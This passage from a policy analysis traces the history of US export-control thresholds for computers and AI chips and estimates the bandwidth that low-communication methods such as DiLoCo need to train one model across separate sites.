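In 1999, a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that users in China were clustering lower-end computers to get more computing power. In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that the control system was ineffective because it covered only individual machines.

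GAO's main evidence was that clusters built from readily available parts could exceed the licensing limit. Since August 2000, a computer for China or Russia had needed a licence if it exceeded 28,000 MTOPS. But people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from such parts, as a Commerce Department advisory committee reported in 1999 and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later confirmed. The fastest mass-market processors of the time scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, far below the limit, but about 20 of them would have added up to 70,000 before any discount. One of the clusters pictured in GAO's report was at a research centre in India, a country subject to the same limit.

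The White House had based its 28,000 MTOPS limit on individual machines. It expected a server with eight processors and 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, and set the limit just above that. Its report to Congress discussed clustering but left clusters out of the calculation. The limit kept rising with the market. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, it went from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 for countries such as China and Russia in 2002, which was the score of a popular type of server with 32 Intel Itanium chips.

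GAO's follow-up report, *Export Controls* (2001), notes that the President's next report, in January 2001, accepted that clustering would make high-performance computing more widely available. The President still raised the limit again, and said he favoured ending the controls because they had no meaningful standard. GAO considered the increase poorly justified.

Deleting Note 4 would not have solved the problem. Export controls apply when goods are shipped, and a buyer could order 20 ordinary computers from several suppliers and connect them later. None of the sellers would have had a cluster to report. GAO also found that the three alternative performance measures then being studied would not have helped, because they all rated individual computers. The 2023 order avoided this problem by requiring the cluster's owner, who knows how the machines are connected, to report it. GAO's finding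 is therefore a stronger argument against rating computers at export than against cluster tests in general.

Part of the finding carries over to AI clusters. When a rule covers only units above a certain size, people can assemble something larger out of smaller units. In 2000, this took only about 20 PC processors. An AI cluster at the order's threshold would take about 101,000 H100s, which only a few companies could buy and few suppliers could deliver. That scale makes the chips much harder to smuggle or hide, but not to split openly between several legal sites.

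Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that building a cluster was easier than running one. The operator had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between computers, disks and archives. Without software from a vendor, people had to do this by hand. A cluster of 70,000 MTOPS was therefore less useful than a commercial supercomputer with the same rating. The difficulty of running a cluster is a smaller obstacle in AI training today, because developers can use existing software to divide a model among thousands of chips.

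GAO recommended that the government convene a panel of experts to look for better controls. The Commerce and Defense Departments objected that they were already studying the subject, although they gave GAO no documents to show it. GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

On 24 April 2006, the Commerce Department replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The United States and Japan had proposed the new formula to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, and the group had adopted it the previous December. It is much simpler:

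APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the peak rate at which a processor adds and multiplies numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new control level was 0.75 WT. The formula has no term for link speed and no discount for large numbers of processors.

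Notes 5 and 6 to the new formula kept the old distinction between types of link. Exporters had to add the performance of processors that worked together on specially designed hardware (Note 6), but not of those connected by local area networks, shared input and output connections or links that rely on software (Note 5). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) applied these notes to actual products. A cluster on a common industry network such as Ethernet, InfiniBand or Myrinet had the APP of its fastest node, while exporters had to add up every node in a cluster on a proprietary network such as SGI's NUMAlink or IBM's HPS.

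The guide's two examples show how much this mattered. Both use AMD Opteron processors that run at 2.6 billion cycles per second and perform two operations per cycle. Each processor therefore has a peak rate of 0.0052 trillion operations per second and an APP of 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. The first example connects four-processor nodes by Ethernet. The second is a Cray XT3, a supercomputer in which Cray's own network joins each processor to its six nearest neighbours. The table compares the two at the same size.

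| | Opteron cluster on Ethernet | Cray XT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 4,096, in 1,024 nodes | 4,096 |
| Combined peak, trillion operations per second | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Processors that count | 4 | 4,096 |
| APP | 0.00624 WT | 6.39 WT |

The XT3's score is 1,024 times the Ethernet cluster's, although the two machines have the same peak rate. An XT3 needs 481 processors to pass 0.75 WT. The Ethernet cluster would stay below 1% of that level with any number of nodes.

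Some of the difference reflects real performance. Cray's network let processors exchange data faster than Ethernet did, which matters for simulations where each part of the problem constantly affects its neighbours. But the exemption did not depend on network speed. The guide also describes a Dell enclosure whose servers used InfiniBand as well as Ethernet, and there too only the two or four processors on a single server counted.

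#### Why the formula changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) gave the official reasons in the rule that introduced APP. CTP counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had become very good at because of added multimedia instructions. It therefore overstated their ability to do scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also underrated vector supercomputers, which the government considered more important for national security, and it was hard to calculate. The practitioner's guide adds that exporters sometimes needed confidential details of a computer's design, and that even then experts disagreed on the correct value.

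Officials had considered keeping link speed in the formula. Alternatives proposed since 1999 ranged from counting processors to including the bandwidth of memory or interconnects. BIS rejected all of them because they raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data than CTP did. According to the guide, the government wanted a rating that was easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as one number. APP meets these criteria because almost anyone can work it out from published specifications.

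The exemption for ordinary clusters was also deliberate. BIS explained that the 0.75 WT level took account of Chinese clusters, built from commodity parts, that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. A government review had looked for a "controllable class" of machines and found it in vector supercomputers and proprietary clusters, which few companies made. Notes 5 and 6 therefore separated computers by whether the government thought it could keep them from other countries. This distinction is reasonable for an export rule, but it doesn't show which sets of processors can work together.

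For AI training, the distinction would give strange results. Large AI clusters commonly use Ethernet or InfiniBand between racks and NVIDIA's proprietary NVLink inside them. Under Notes 5 and 6, a cluster of GB300s would probably count as one rack of 72 chips, however many racks it had. Thousands of Google's TPUs might be counted together, because Google designed the network that joins them. The 2023 order avoided this by setting a network speed instead of naming types of network.

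APP's focus on 64-bit numbers also suits simulations better than AI. An H100 does about 15 times as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 64, and a chip that couldn't handle 64-bit numbers would score zero, however well it trained models. BIS kept APP for rating whole computers, and the control threshold had risen to 29 WT by the time BIS wrote separate rules for AI chips.

### A supercomputer in 41,600 cubic feet

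Those separate rules came in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted exports of advanced chips to China. It also restricted many other goods if they were destined for a "supercomputer" there. Exporters of ordinary components therefore had to consider what kind of machine their products would be used in.

A computing system counted as a supercomputer if it had at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, "within a 41,600 ft3 or smaller envelope". One petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. The volume is about 1,180 cubic metres, or 6,400 square feet of floor filled to 6.5 feet, roughly the height of a server rack.

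A machine that meets the capacity threshold with current chips takes up far less space than the envelope. About 1,500 H100s, at 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second each, reach 100 petaflops, and they fit in fewer than 190 servers of eight. To exceed the envelope, the owner would have to give each server more than 220 cubic feet, about four times the volume of a whole rack. Faster chips would require the owner to waste even more space, so the volume condition excludes fewer machines over time and the definition gradually becomes a plain capacity threshold.

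The volume limit matters when the chips are in separate buildings. Suppose an owner has two halls some distance apart, each with 1,200 H100s, and joins them with fast fibre. Together they have about 160 petaflops, but each hall has only about 80, so no space of 41,600 cubic feet contains 100 petaflops. Read literally, the definition covers neither hall.

BIS explained its intention a year later in replies to comments on the rule. A commenter had asked what one of the notes to the definition meant by "closely coupled compute cores" and whether the type of interconnect mattered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) answered that supercomputers typically have thousands of cores working in parallel "in the same location", with a high-speed interconnect "such as Infiniband or Ethernet". It did not have in mind computers connected over long distances through the internet. It also said that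 the note was a general description and added no requirements to the main definition.

This guidance reversed BIS's 2006 position, which had treated Ethernet and InfiniBand links as a reason not to count a cluster's nodes together. It instead gave both as examples of what connects a supercomputer. The change is consistent with how much faster these networks had become. The guidance covered computers in a single hall and computers linked over the public internet, but not computers in two campus buildings joined by private fibre.

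A limit based on buildings would also have had problems. The 2022 controls also covered factories that make advanced chips, and for these the Bureau of Industry and Security used an existing definition of "facilities" that treats each building as separate. Its *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) advised exporters dealing with a campus to take care that their goods were going only to an unrestricted building. This is workable for factories because a production line stays in one building, but a training run can move to the building next door through a cable.

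Commenters also pointed out that a computer can become a supercomputer after the sale. An operator in China could upgrade an installation past the threshold with parts from other suppliers, and an exporter who had relied on the buyer's statement would not know. One commenter asked BIS to publish a list of known supercomputers. BIS replied that it would keep adding organisations involved with supercomputers to its list of restricted buyers, and that it expected exporters to evaluate the information they received in the normal course of business, not to collect statements from every computer user in China. Exporters therefore still had to judge a machine that the buyer could change later, which was the weakness GAO had found in 2000.

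The thresholds also fit AI training poorly. The 1,500 H100s needed to reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits perform about 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second at 16 bits, only 1.5% of the 2023 order's threshold. A maker could also reduce a chip's 64-bit and 32-bit speed with little harm to its use for AI, which depends mainly on shorter numbers. The chips would then fall further below the supercomputer threshold while training models just as fast.

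### The 600 GB/s limit for chips

The October 2022 rule also applied a link criterion to individual chips. A chip needed a licence for China if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s. The score was the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The transfer rate was the total in both directions across all the chip's inputs and outputs except memory.

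The second condition, on transfer rate, was meant to single out chips suited to large clusters. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a maker could escape it by lowering either figure, and the transfer rate was much less valuable than the other.

NVIDIA made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. They matched the A100 and H100 in the computing speed that AI training uses, but had slower links, with a transfer rate of 400 GB/s. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says NVIDIA "had designed its China-specific chips" around the interconnect parameter. This was legal because a chip with slower links needed no licence, even if it was as fast as the H100. The H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,840, more than three times the limit.

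The slower links reduce training efficiency less than one might expect from the drop from 600 to 400 GB/s. A combined rate of 400 GB/s in both directions is 1,600 Gbit/s each way, still twice the 800 Gbit/s per chip that a modern network provides between racks. Developers use the fast links between neighbouring chips mainly for tensor parallelism, which splits each layer among several chips. With slower links, they can split each layer among fewer chips and rely more on pipeline parallelism, which makes training somewhat less efficient but still possible.

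The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to a similar view in the October 2023 rule, writing that some chips outside the original controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter. In one reply to commenters, BIS said it had kept the parameter, but the revised criteria in the same document don't include it, so the reply was probably a drafting error. By the time the change took effect on 17 November 2023, companies had been able to sell the slower-linked chips to China without a licence for about thirteen months.

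#### What replaced it

Under the revised rule, a chip for data centres falls into the most restricted group in either of two ways:

- its total processing performance, a clearer version of the earlier score, is at least 4,800, or
- its total processing performance is at least 1,600 and its performance density, the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, is at least 5.92.

A second group of somewhat weaker chips could go to China after the exporter notified BIS, unless the government objected within 25 days.

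The density condition addresses clustering directly. BIS wrote that it was meant to stop buyers from getting round the limit on the total by purchasing more of a smaller chip. Three chips that score 1,600 each match one that scores 4,800, so a limit on the total alone would have left the smaller chips uncontrolled. A chip designed to score 4,700, just under that limit, would need an area of more than 794 square millimetres to fall below the density limit. Large chips are expensive to make, so escaping this rule costs the maker more than slowing a link did.

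When BIS added this condition, it assumed buyers would connect the chips well enough to use them together. Notes 5 and 6 were based on the opposite assumption for any cluster on a standard network. The new assumption suits AI training better because developers can adapt to slower links.

Multiplying by the length of the numbers also solves part of the number-format problem in the 2023 order. An H100 scores almost the same at 8 bits (15,832) as at 16. The adjustment works less well for the newer Rubin chip, which scores 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 4 bits, but that is a difference of about 2.2 times, compared with almost nine times for the unadjusted rates.

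A rule on clusters can't simply copy BIS's decision to drop links. BIS could do without them because it controlled each chip separately and never had to say where a group of chips ended. The executive order, issued two weeks after BIS announced the revised rule, had to define that boundary.

A link speed limit for a whole cluster may also be harder to evade than one for a single chip, depending on where the limit is set. NVIDIA could reduce its chips' link speed below 600 GB/s because they were still good for training at 400 GB/s. An owner who wanted to stay under the order's limit of 100 Gbit/s per link would have had to give up much more speed, since a GB300 normally has 800 Gbit/s to the rest of the building. If training inside one building slows down badly below the limit, few owners will use slower links to avoid a report. The limit is much weaker between buildings or cities if developers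 can train well there on links below it.

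## How much bandwidth does training across separate sites need?

Training one model across several sites can require anywhere from less than 1 Gbit/s to hundreds of Gbit/s between them, depending mainly on how often the sites exchange data and how much they compress it. The bandwidth threshold is 100 Gbit/s in the 2023 executive order, 300 Gbit/s in the 2024 draft rule, and 25 Gbit/s in MIRI's draft treaty.

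### The formula

Suppose each site trains a full copy of the model, so that the sites have to average their gradients. They usually do this in a ring. With R sites, each site cuts its gradients into R equal pieces. The pieces travel round the ring once to be added up, and a second time so that every site receives every total. Each trip takes R − 1 transfers, so a site sends 2 × (R − 1)/R times the full set of gradients and receives the same amount. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, use this figure as the minimum traffic for such a merge. The multiplier is 1 for two sites, 1.75 for eight and almost 2 for many. Rounding it up to 2 gives the bandwidth each site needs in each direction:

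bandwidth ≈ 2 × parameters × bits per value ÷ time between exchanges

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, each training step takes 10 seconds, and each site sends two values per parameter in every exchange. If the sites exchange 16-bit gradients at every step, each one sends 2 × 10^11 × 16 = 3.2 × 10^12 bits in 10 seconds, or 320 Gbit/s. If they exchange 4-bit values every 100 steps, each one sends 8 × 10^11 bits in 1,000 seconds, or 0.8 Gbit/s.

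| Exchange | Bits per value | Gbit/s per site | Limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 16 | 320 | 25, 100 and 300 |
| Every step | 4 | 80 | 25 |
| Every 10 steps | 16 | 32 | 25 |
| Every 30 steps | 16 | 11 | None |
| Every 100 steps | 16 | 3.2 | None |
| Every 100 steps | 4 | 0.8 | None |

The result depends heavily on the 10-second step, and faster hardware makes steps shorter. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so the length of a step is 6 × parameters × tokens per step ÷ FLOP/s. Putting this into the formula cancels out the number of parameters:

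bandwidth ≈ bits per value × FLOP/s ÷ (3 × tokens per step × steps between exchanges)

FLOP/s here means the useful computing rate of all the sites together. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 63 million tokens per step for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. With that many tokens, the 10-second example corresponds to only about 9,500 H100s at 40% utilisation. Sites that together reached the order's 10^20 operations per second would each need about 3,400 Gbit/s to exchange 16-bit gradients at every step, or about 8.5 Gbit/s to exchange 4-bit values every 100 steps. Sites with the combined capacity of Meta's Prometheus would each need about 64 Gbit/s for the 4-bit exchange, which is above the treaty's limit but below the order's.

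The cancellation holds only for models that use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 use a fraction of their parameters for each token, but the sites still have to merge all of them, so these models need more bandwidth for the same amount of computing.

### Local training with periodic merging

Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication") in 2023. Many later methods build on it. It works as follows:

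1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy, or replica, on different text for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the shared starting ones. The difference is its "outer gradient".
4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. An "outer optimiser" uses the average to update the shared parameters. It has momentum, which means that part of each earlier update carries over into the next.
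6. Every site loads the updated parameters and starts again.

The momentum in step 5 produces much better models than simply averaging the replicas. The procedure still isn't equivalent to ordinary training, because the replicas drift apart between merges. In the original experiments, the replicas trained for up to 500 steps between merges with only a small loss of quality.

Basic DiLoCo sends everything at once while the chips wait, so its peak bandwidth is much higher than its average. To keep chips busy 95% of the time in the 100-billion-parameter example, the sites would have to finish each exchange within 53 seconds after every 1,000 seconds of training. That takes 15 Gbit/s at 4 bits, or 61 Gbit/s at 16 bits.

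Charles and colleagues simulated the same trade-off for two real model designs, again with chips busy 95% of the time:

| Model | Every step | Every 100 steps | Every 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 26-second steps | 324 Gbit/s | 34 Gbit/s | 13 Gbit/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B, 20-second steps | 687 Gbit/s | 72 Gbit/s | 28 Gbit/s |

So even the 2023 method could take large models below the order's limit, though not always below the treaty's.

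### Streaming DiLoCo

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to reduce the peak:

- **Fragments.** The sites merge a few layers at a time on a staggered schedule. With 3 of a model's 24 layers in each fragment, the peak falls by a factor of 8, while the total traffic stays the same.
- **Overlap.** Each site keeps training while a fragment is in transit, then blends the merged version with its own. Delays of up to 10 steps raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by less than 0.2%, though the researchers recommend at most 5.
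- **Low precision.** The sites send outer gradients as 4-bit numbers but add them up at 32 bits.

The Streaming DiLoCo paper describes training a model with one billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, using two replicas that merged every 100 steps. Ordinary data parallelism would exchange 4,418 terabytes, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11. Both methods reached a loss of 2.45. On a 1 Gbit/s link, the run would take 1,097 hours with data parallelism and 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo, compared with 6.75 hours if bandwidth were unlimited.

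The evidence for larger models comes from a simulation. Douillard and colleagues estimate that models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters need 1 to 5 Gbit/s to keep chips busy 95% of the time, compared with 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s respectively for data parallelism. The simulation does not account for the speed of links inside each site.

The changes also depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a retest of the overlap without fragments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With a 5-step delay, training broke down after about 900 steps, and after about 500 steps with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. Merging a little of the model at a time seems to make it safe to use slightly outdated values.

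### Compression with error feedback

Simple rounding works down to about four bits per value. Google researchers tested lower precision on a model with two billion parameters in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Compared with 16-bit values, 4-bit values raised the loss by 0.09%, 2-bit values by 32% and 1-bit values by 83%.

Sites can go further by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. This is error feedback. Each site keeps a running store of what it has not yet sent. At every merge it adds the new outer gradient to the store, sends a compressed version of the sum, and keeps the difference:

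sent = compress(β × store + outer gradient)

new store = β × store + outer gradient − sent

The factor β is slightly below 1, so old leftover values shrink over time. Without a store, the small values are permanently lost when they are dropped, and Douillard and colleagues found that this loss harmed training much more than low precision did.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet using SparseLoCo, a method that includes error feedback. Each participant sent the 64 largest values from every block of 4,096, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That is 896 bits per block, or about 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than sending every value at 32 bits. Two-bit values worked here although they failed in Google's test, probably because error feedback preserved what the rounding lost.

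This saving shrinks as more sites join. Each participant downloaded every other participant's compressed update in full, so its download grew with the number of participants. In a ring, each participant's traffic levels off at twice the size of the update. Beyond about 37 participants, each would download more than in a 4-bit ring.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the earlier versions of DiLoCo, one slow or broken site can hold up all the others. Hardware failures are routine in large runs. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, cites 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 405B.

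Google's Decoupled DiLoCo lets each site, or "learner", train continuously without waiting for the others. Learners send their progress to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. At each step, the program merges the learners' versions of one of the model's 24 fragments. It needs only one learner to be ready, but waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text since the last merge. The program then sends the merged fragment back, and each learner swaps it in without stopping.

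Each fragment is synchronised every 24 steps, so the 100-billion-parameter example needs about 3.3 Gbit/s at 4 bits per parameter. In Google's simulation of a five-billion-parameter model with 1-second steps and eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbit/s at 4 bits per parameter to keep chips busy 95% of the time, while data parallelism needed 198 Gbit/s. The formula gives 1.5 and 140 Gbit/s, both within a factor of two of the simulated results.

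Google also ran the method on real long-distance links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters using eight learners in four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data centre. Conventional training over the same links was more than 20 times slower, but the paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

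The low average excludes the extra traffic when a site joins partway through training or returns after a long failure. The site first has to copy the parameters and the optimiser's records from another learner, about three values per parameter. In the 100-billion-parameter example, copying these at 16 bits per value within 24 steps requires an extra 20 Gbit/s, and a slower link would make training pause.

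The sites don't need identical hardware either. In a small test with two generations of Google's TPUs, the learners differed in speed by 18% or more, but training without making them wait for each other at every merge produced about as good a model as waiting did. So an owner could combine older and newer sites in one run.

### Splitting the model between sites

All these methods require each site to hold the whole model. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each site some of the layers. The sites then exchange intermediate results instead of gradients, and the traffic depends on how much text passes through the model:

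bandwidth in each direction ≈ tokens per second × width of the model × bits per value

A model's width is the number of values that one layer passes to the next for each token. Covenant-72B has a width of 8,192, so at 16 bits per value, each token requires sending about 131,000 bits in each direction. Its training run processed about 190,000 tokens per second with 20 participants. Sending the values for all those tokens across one boundary between sites would have required about 24 Gbit/s. Sites with a combined peak of 10^20 operations per second could process nearly 500 times as many tokens per second with the same model, and would need about 12,000 Gbit/s.

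Sites can't postpone this exchange as they can with DiLoCo, because the next layers can't run until the intermediate results arrive. But sites can compress those results. Epoch AI describes a method from the company Pluralis that shrinks them by a factor of up to 100. Pluralis used it to train a model with eight billion parameters. A 100-fold reduction would lower the required bandwidth from 12,000 Gbit/s to 120 Gbit/s.

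Wider models also help, because doubling the width doubles the traffic per token but roughly quadruples the computation, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time communicating. Pipeline splitting is therefore most useful for joining many machines with little memory. Large sites that can each hold a full copy of the model need much less bandwidth if they use DiLoCo instead.

### Reinforcement learning

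Developers now follow the initial training on large amounts of text (pretraining) with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training hardware adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the chip time goes into writing the attempts, which chips can do separately because one attempt doesn't depend on another.

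A site that only generates attempts receives new parameters and sends back text. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 512 gigabits at 16 bits per parameter, so receiving a new version every 10 minutes requires about 0.85 Gbit/s. Sending back a million tokens per second, at 32 bits each, requires only 0.03 Gbit/s. Neither figure depends on how many chips the site has, as long as it receives each version once and copies it internally.

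In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the sites that generate text also don't have to wait for the newest parameters. They keep working with a version that is often 2 to 5 training steps old while they download the next one.

The largest example in Epoch AI's review is INTELLECT-2, a run by Prime Intellect with more than 800 nodes. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as those that did the training. But INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a finished model, so the compute-intensive pretraining had already been done elsewhere. The nodes that update the parameters still have to exchange gradients, over fast links or by one of the methods above. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, at a central site.

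One well-connected site could update the model while several others, on links of about 1 Gbit/s, supply most of the computing power. A cluster test based on link speed would count only the first site's chips.

### The cost of more replicas

Low-communication training usually needs more computation to reach the same quality, and the penalty grows with the number of replicas. Charles and colleagues measured this penalty most systematically. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with data parallelism and with DiLoCo at 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas, merging every 30 steps. They used about 20 tokens per parameter and searched for the best settings for each model and method. They then used the trends from these runs to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, with up to four replicas.

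The table shows the change in loss compared with data parallelism. The last column converts the result for eight replicas into extra computation, using the study's finding that loss is proportional to parameters^−0.0953. Computation grows with the square of the parameters here because larger models were also trained on more text.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Computation needed at 8 |
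|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% | 1.9 times |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4 times |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | 1.3 times |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 times |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | |

The penalty shrinks as models grow. At 10 billion parameters, training with two replicas did slightly better than data parallelism, and training with four needed about 6% more computation.

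Epoch AI reads the study as showing a 1.5-fold loss of computation at eight replicas. That is somewhat higher than the measured result for the largest model, but close to the 1.6-fold loss implied by the study's combined formula for all sizes. Epoch AI then extrapolates to about 6-fold at 10,000 replicas, which follows if the penalty keeps growing by the same proportion each time the number of replicas is multiplied by eight. The extrapolated figure is much less reliable. The same method gives about 2.7-fold when it starts from 1.25-fold, and almost 9-fold when it starts from the combined formula. Charles and colleagues also tried four types of formula, and the simple power law behind this kind of extrapolation predicted the results they had held back least accurately.

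It is also doubtful that anyone could run DiLoCo with 10,000 replicas in practice. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant processed about 393,000 tokens per step. With 10,000 such participants, the run would use up its 1.1 trillion tokens in 280 steps, which allows only nine merges. To take more steps, each replica would have to process far less text per step, but chips work inefficiently on very small batches. DiLoCo tolerates larger combined batches than data parallelism, but according to the study's formula, the best combined batch size grows only about 23-fold between one replica and 10,000.

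None of this is a serious obstacle for an owner with a few large sites. At the sizes tested, splitting a run between two or four sites adds almost nothing to its cost, and splitting it between eight adds perhaps a quarter. Tests with more than eight replicas are rare. Google tried 16 replicas on a model with two billion parameters and found slightly worse results, mainly on images.

### Training over the internet

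Ordinary data parallelism is too slow to be practical on home connections. Epoch AI calculates that at an upload speed of 0.06 Gbit/s, a single update of DeepSeek-V3 would take eight days and the whole training run about 5,000 years. But several groups have trained sizeable models over the internet with low-communication methods. The table compares the largest of these with models trained in conventional clusters. Lidin and colleagues measured all the benchmark scores in the same way. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%, and HellaSwag tests common sense. The FLOP figures are 6 × parameters × tokens.

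| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 76.2 |
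| LLM360 K2 | Cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s in total. The run used DiLoCo with 8-bit values and merged the nodes' updates every 100 steps. The nodes trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes merging, so the chips were busy 82% of the time. Moving the data for each merge in 8.3 minutes takes only about 0.3 Gbit/s per node. INTELLECT-1 scored lower than LLaMA-2-7B, which was trained with a similar amount of computation, on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, but the gap was less than 1.5 points on three of them.

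Covenant-72B was the largest run of its kind when it appeared in March 2026. Anyone with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips could take part, and a blockchain system paid participants whose updates improved the model. At least 70 participants took part during the run, with an average of 17 and a maximum of 20 contributing to each merge. They trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, between merges. Lidin and colleagues report that each merge took 70 seconds on connections of 0.5 Gbit/s down and 0.11 Gbit/s up. On those figures, the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time.

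The reported merging time of 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the link speeds. At 0.22 bits per parameter, each update is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 0.11 Gbit/s would take over two minutes, and downloading the other 19 at 0.5 Gbit/s would take ten minutes. Either the participants had faster connections than stated, or much of the transfer happened during training. Even downloading all the updates within the 70 seconds would need only about 4.3 Gbit/s, well below the lowest of the three limits.

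The model's quality is roughly that of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B. It did better than both on MMLU and worse than both on HellaSwag. These results are good evidence that training over slow links doesn't ruin a model of this size. We can't tell from them how much slow links reduce quality, because the three models were trained on different text. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is still far behind current ones.

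### The gap to frontier runs

Training Covenant-72B took about one-eightieth of the computation used for Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, calculated from parameters and tokens in the same way) and about one two-hundredth of the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, could do the same amount of training in under three and a half hours.

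In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also estimated that Covenant AI's network did useful computation at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. This rate looks too high. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced SparseLoCo, gives about 8 million tokens per step for the whole network. With the reported timings, this comes to about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, more than 3,000 times slower than the same data centre.

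The gap is wider still in carefully controlled tests. Google's largest direct comparison of Decoupled DiLoCo with conventional training, by total computation, trained a five-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The two methods scored almost the same on text (69.8 and 70.1) and images (58.8 and 58.7). The 12-billion-parameter run across the United States tested speed on real links but not model quality. The published evidence therefore shows that a handful of sites can train models of around 10 billion parameters with little or no loss of quality, and that about 20 sites can train a decent 72-billion-parameter model. The low bandwidth figures for models of 100 billion parameters or more come from formulas and simulations.

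Extrapolating to larger models is fairly safe for a few sites, because the penalty fell with model size in every test by Charles and colleagues. It is much less safe for thousands of sites. AI companies have more experience with large runs across several data centres, but they publish few details and use much faster links.

Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to hold back training over the internet. The computation used in such runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training runs would catch up with frontier models in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up within the decade, because small groups would struggle to gather enough chips. A company that already owns the chips doesn't have this problem, and could train across its sites on links below all three limits.

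## How can large linked sites fall outside a per-site test?

A company can stay under a per-site threshold by building several medium-sized data centres instead of one large one, even if it links them and trains a single model on all of them. Large companies already train models across sites, and the reasons they give are unrelated to regulation.

### Why companies build several sites

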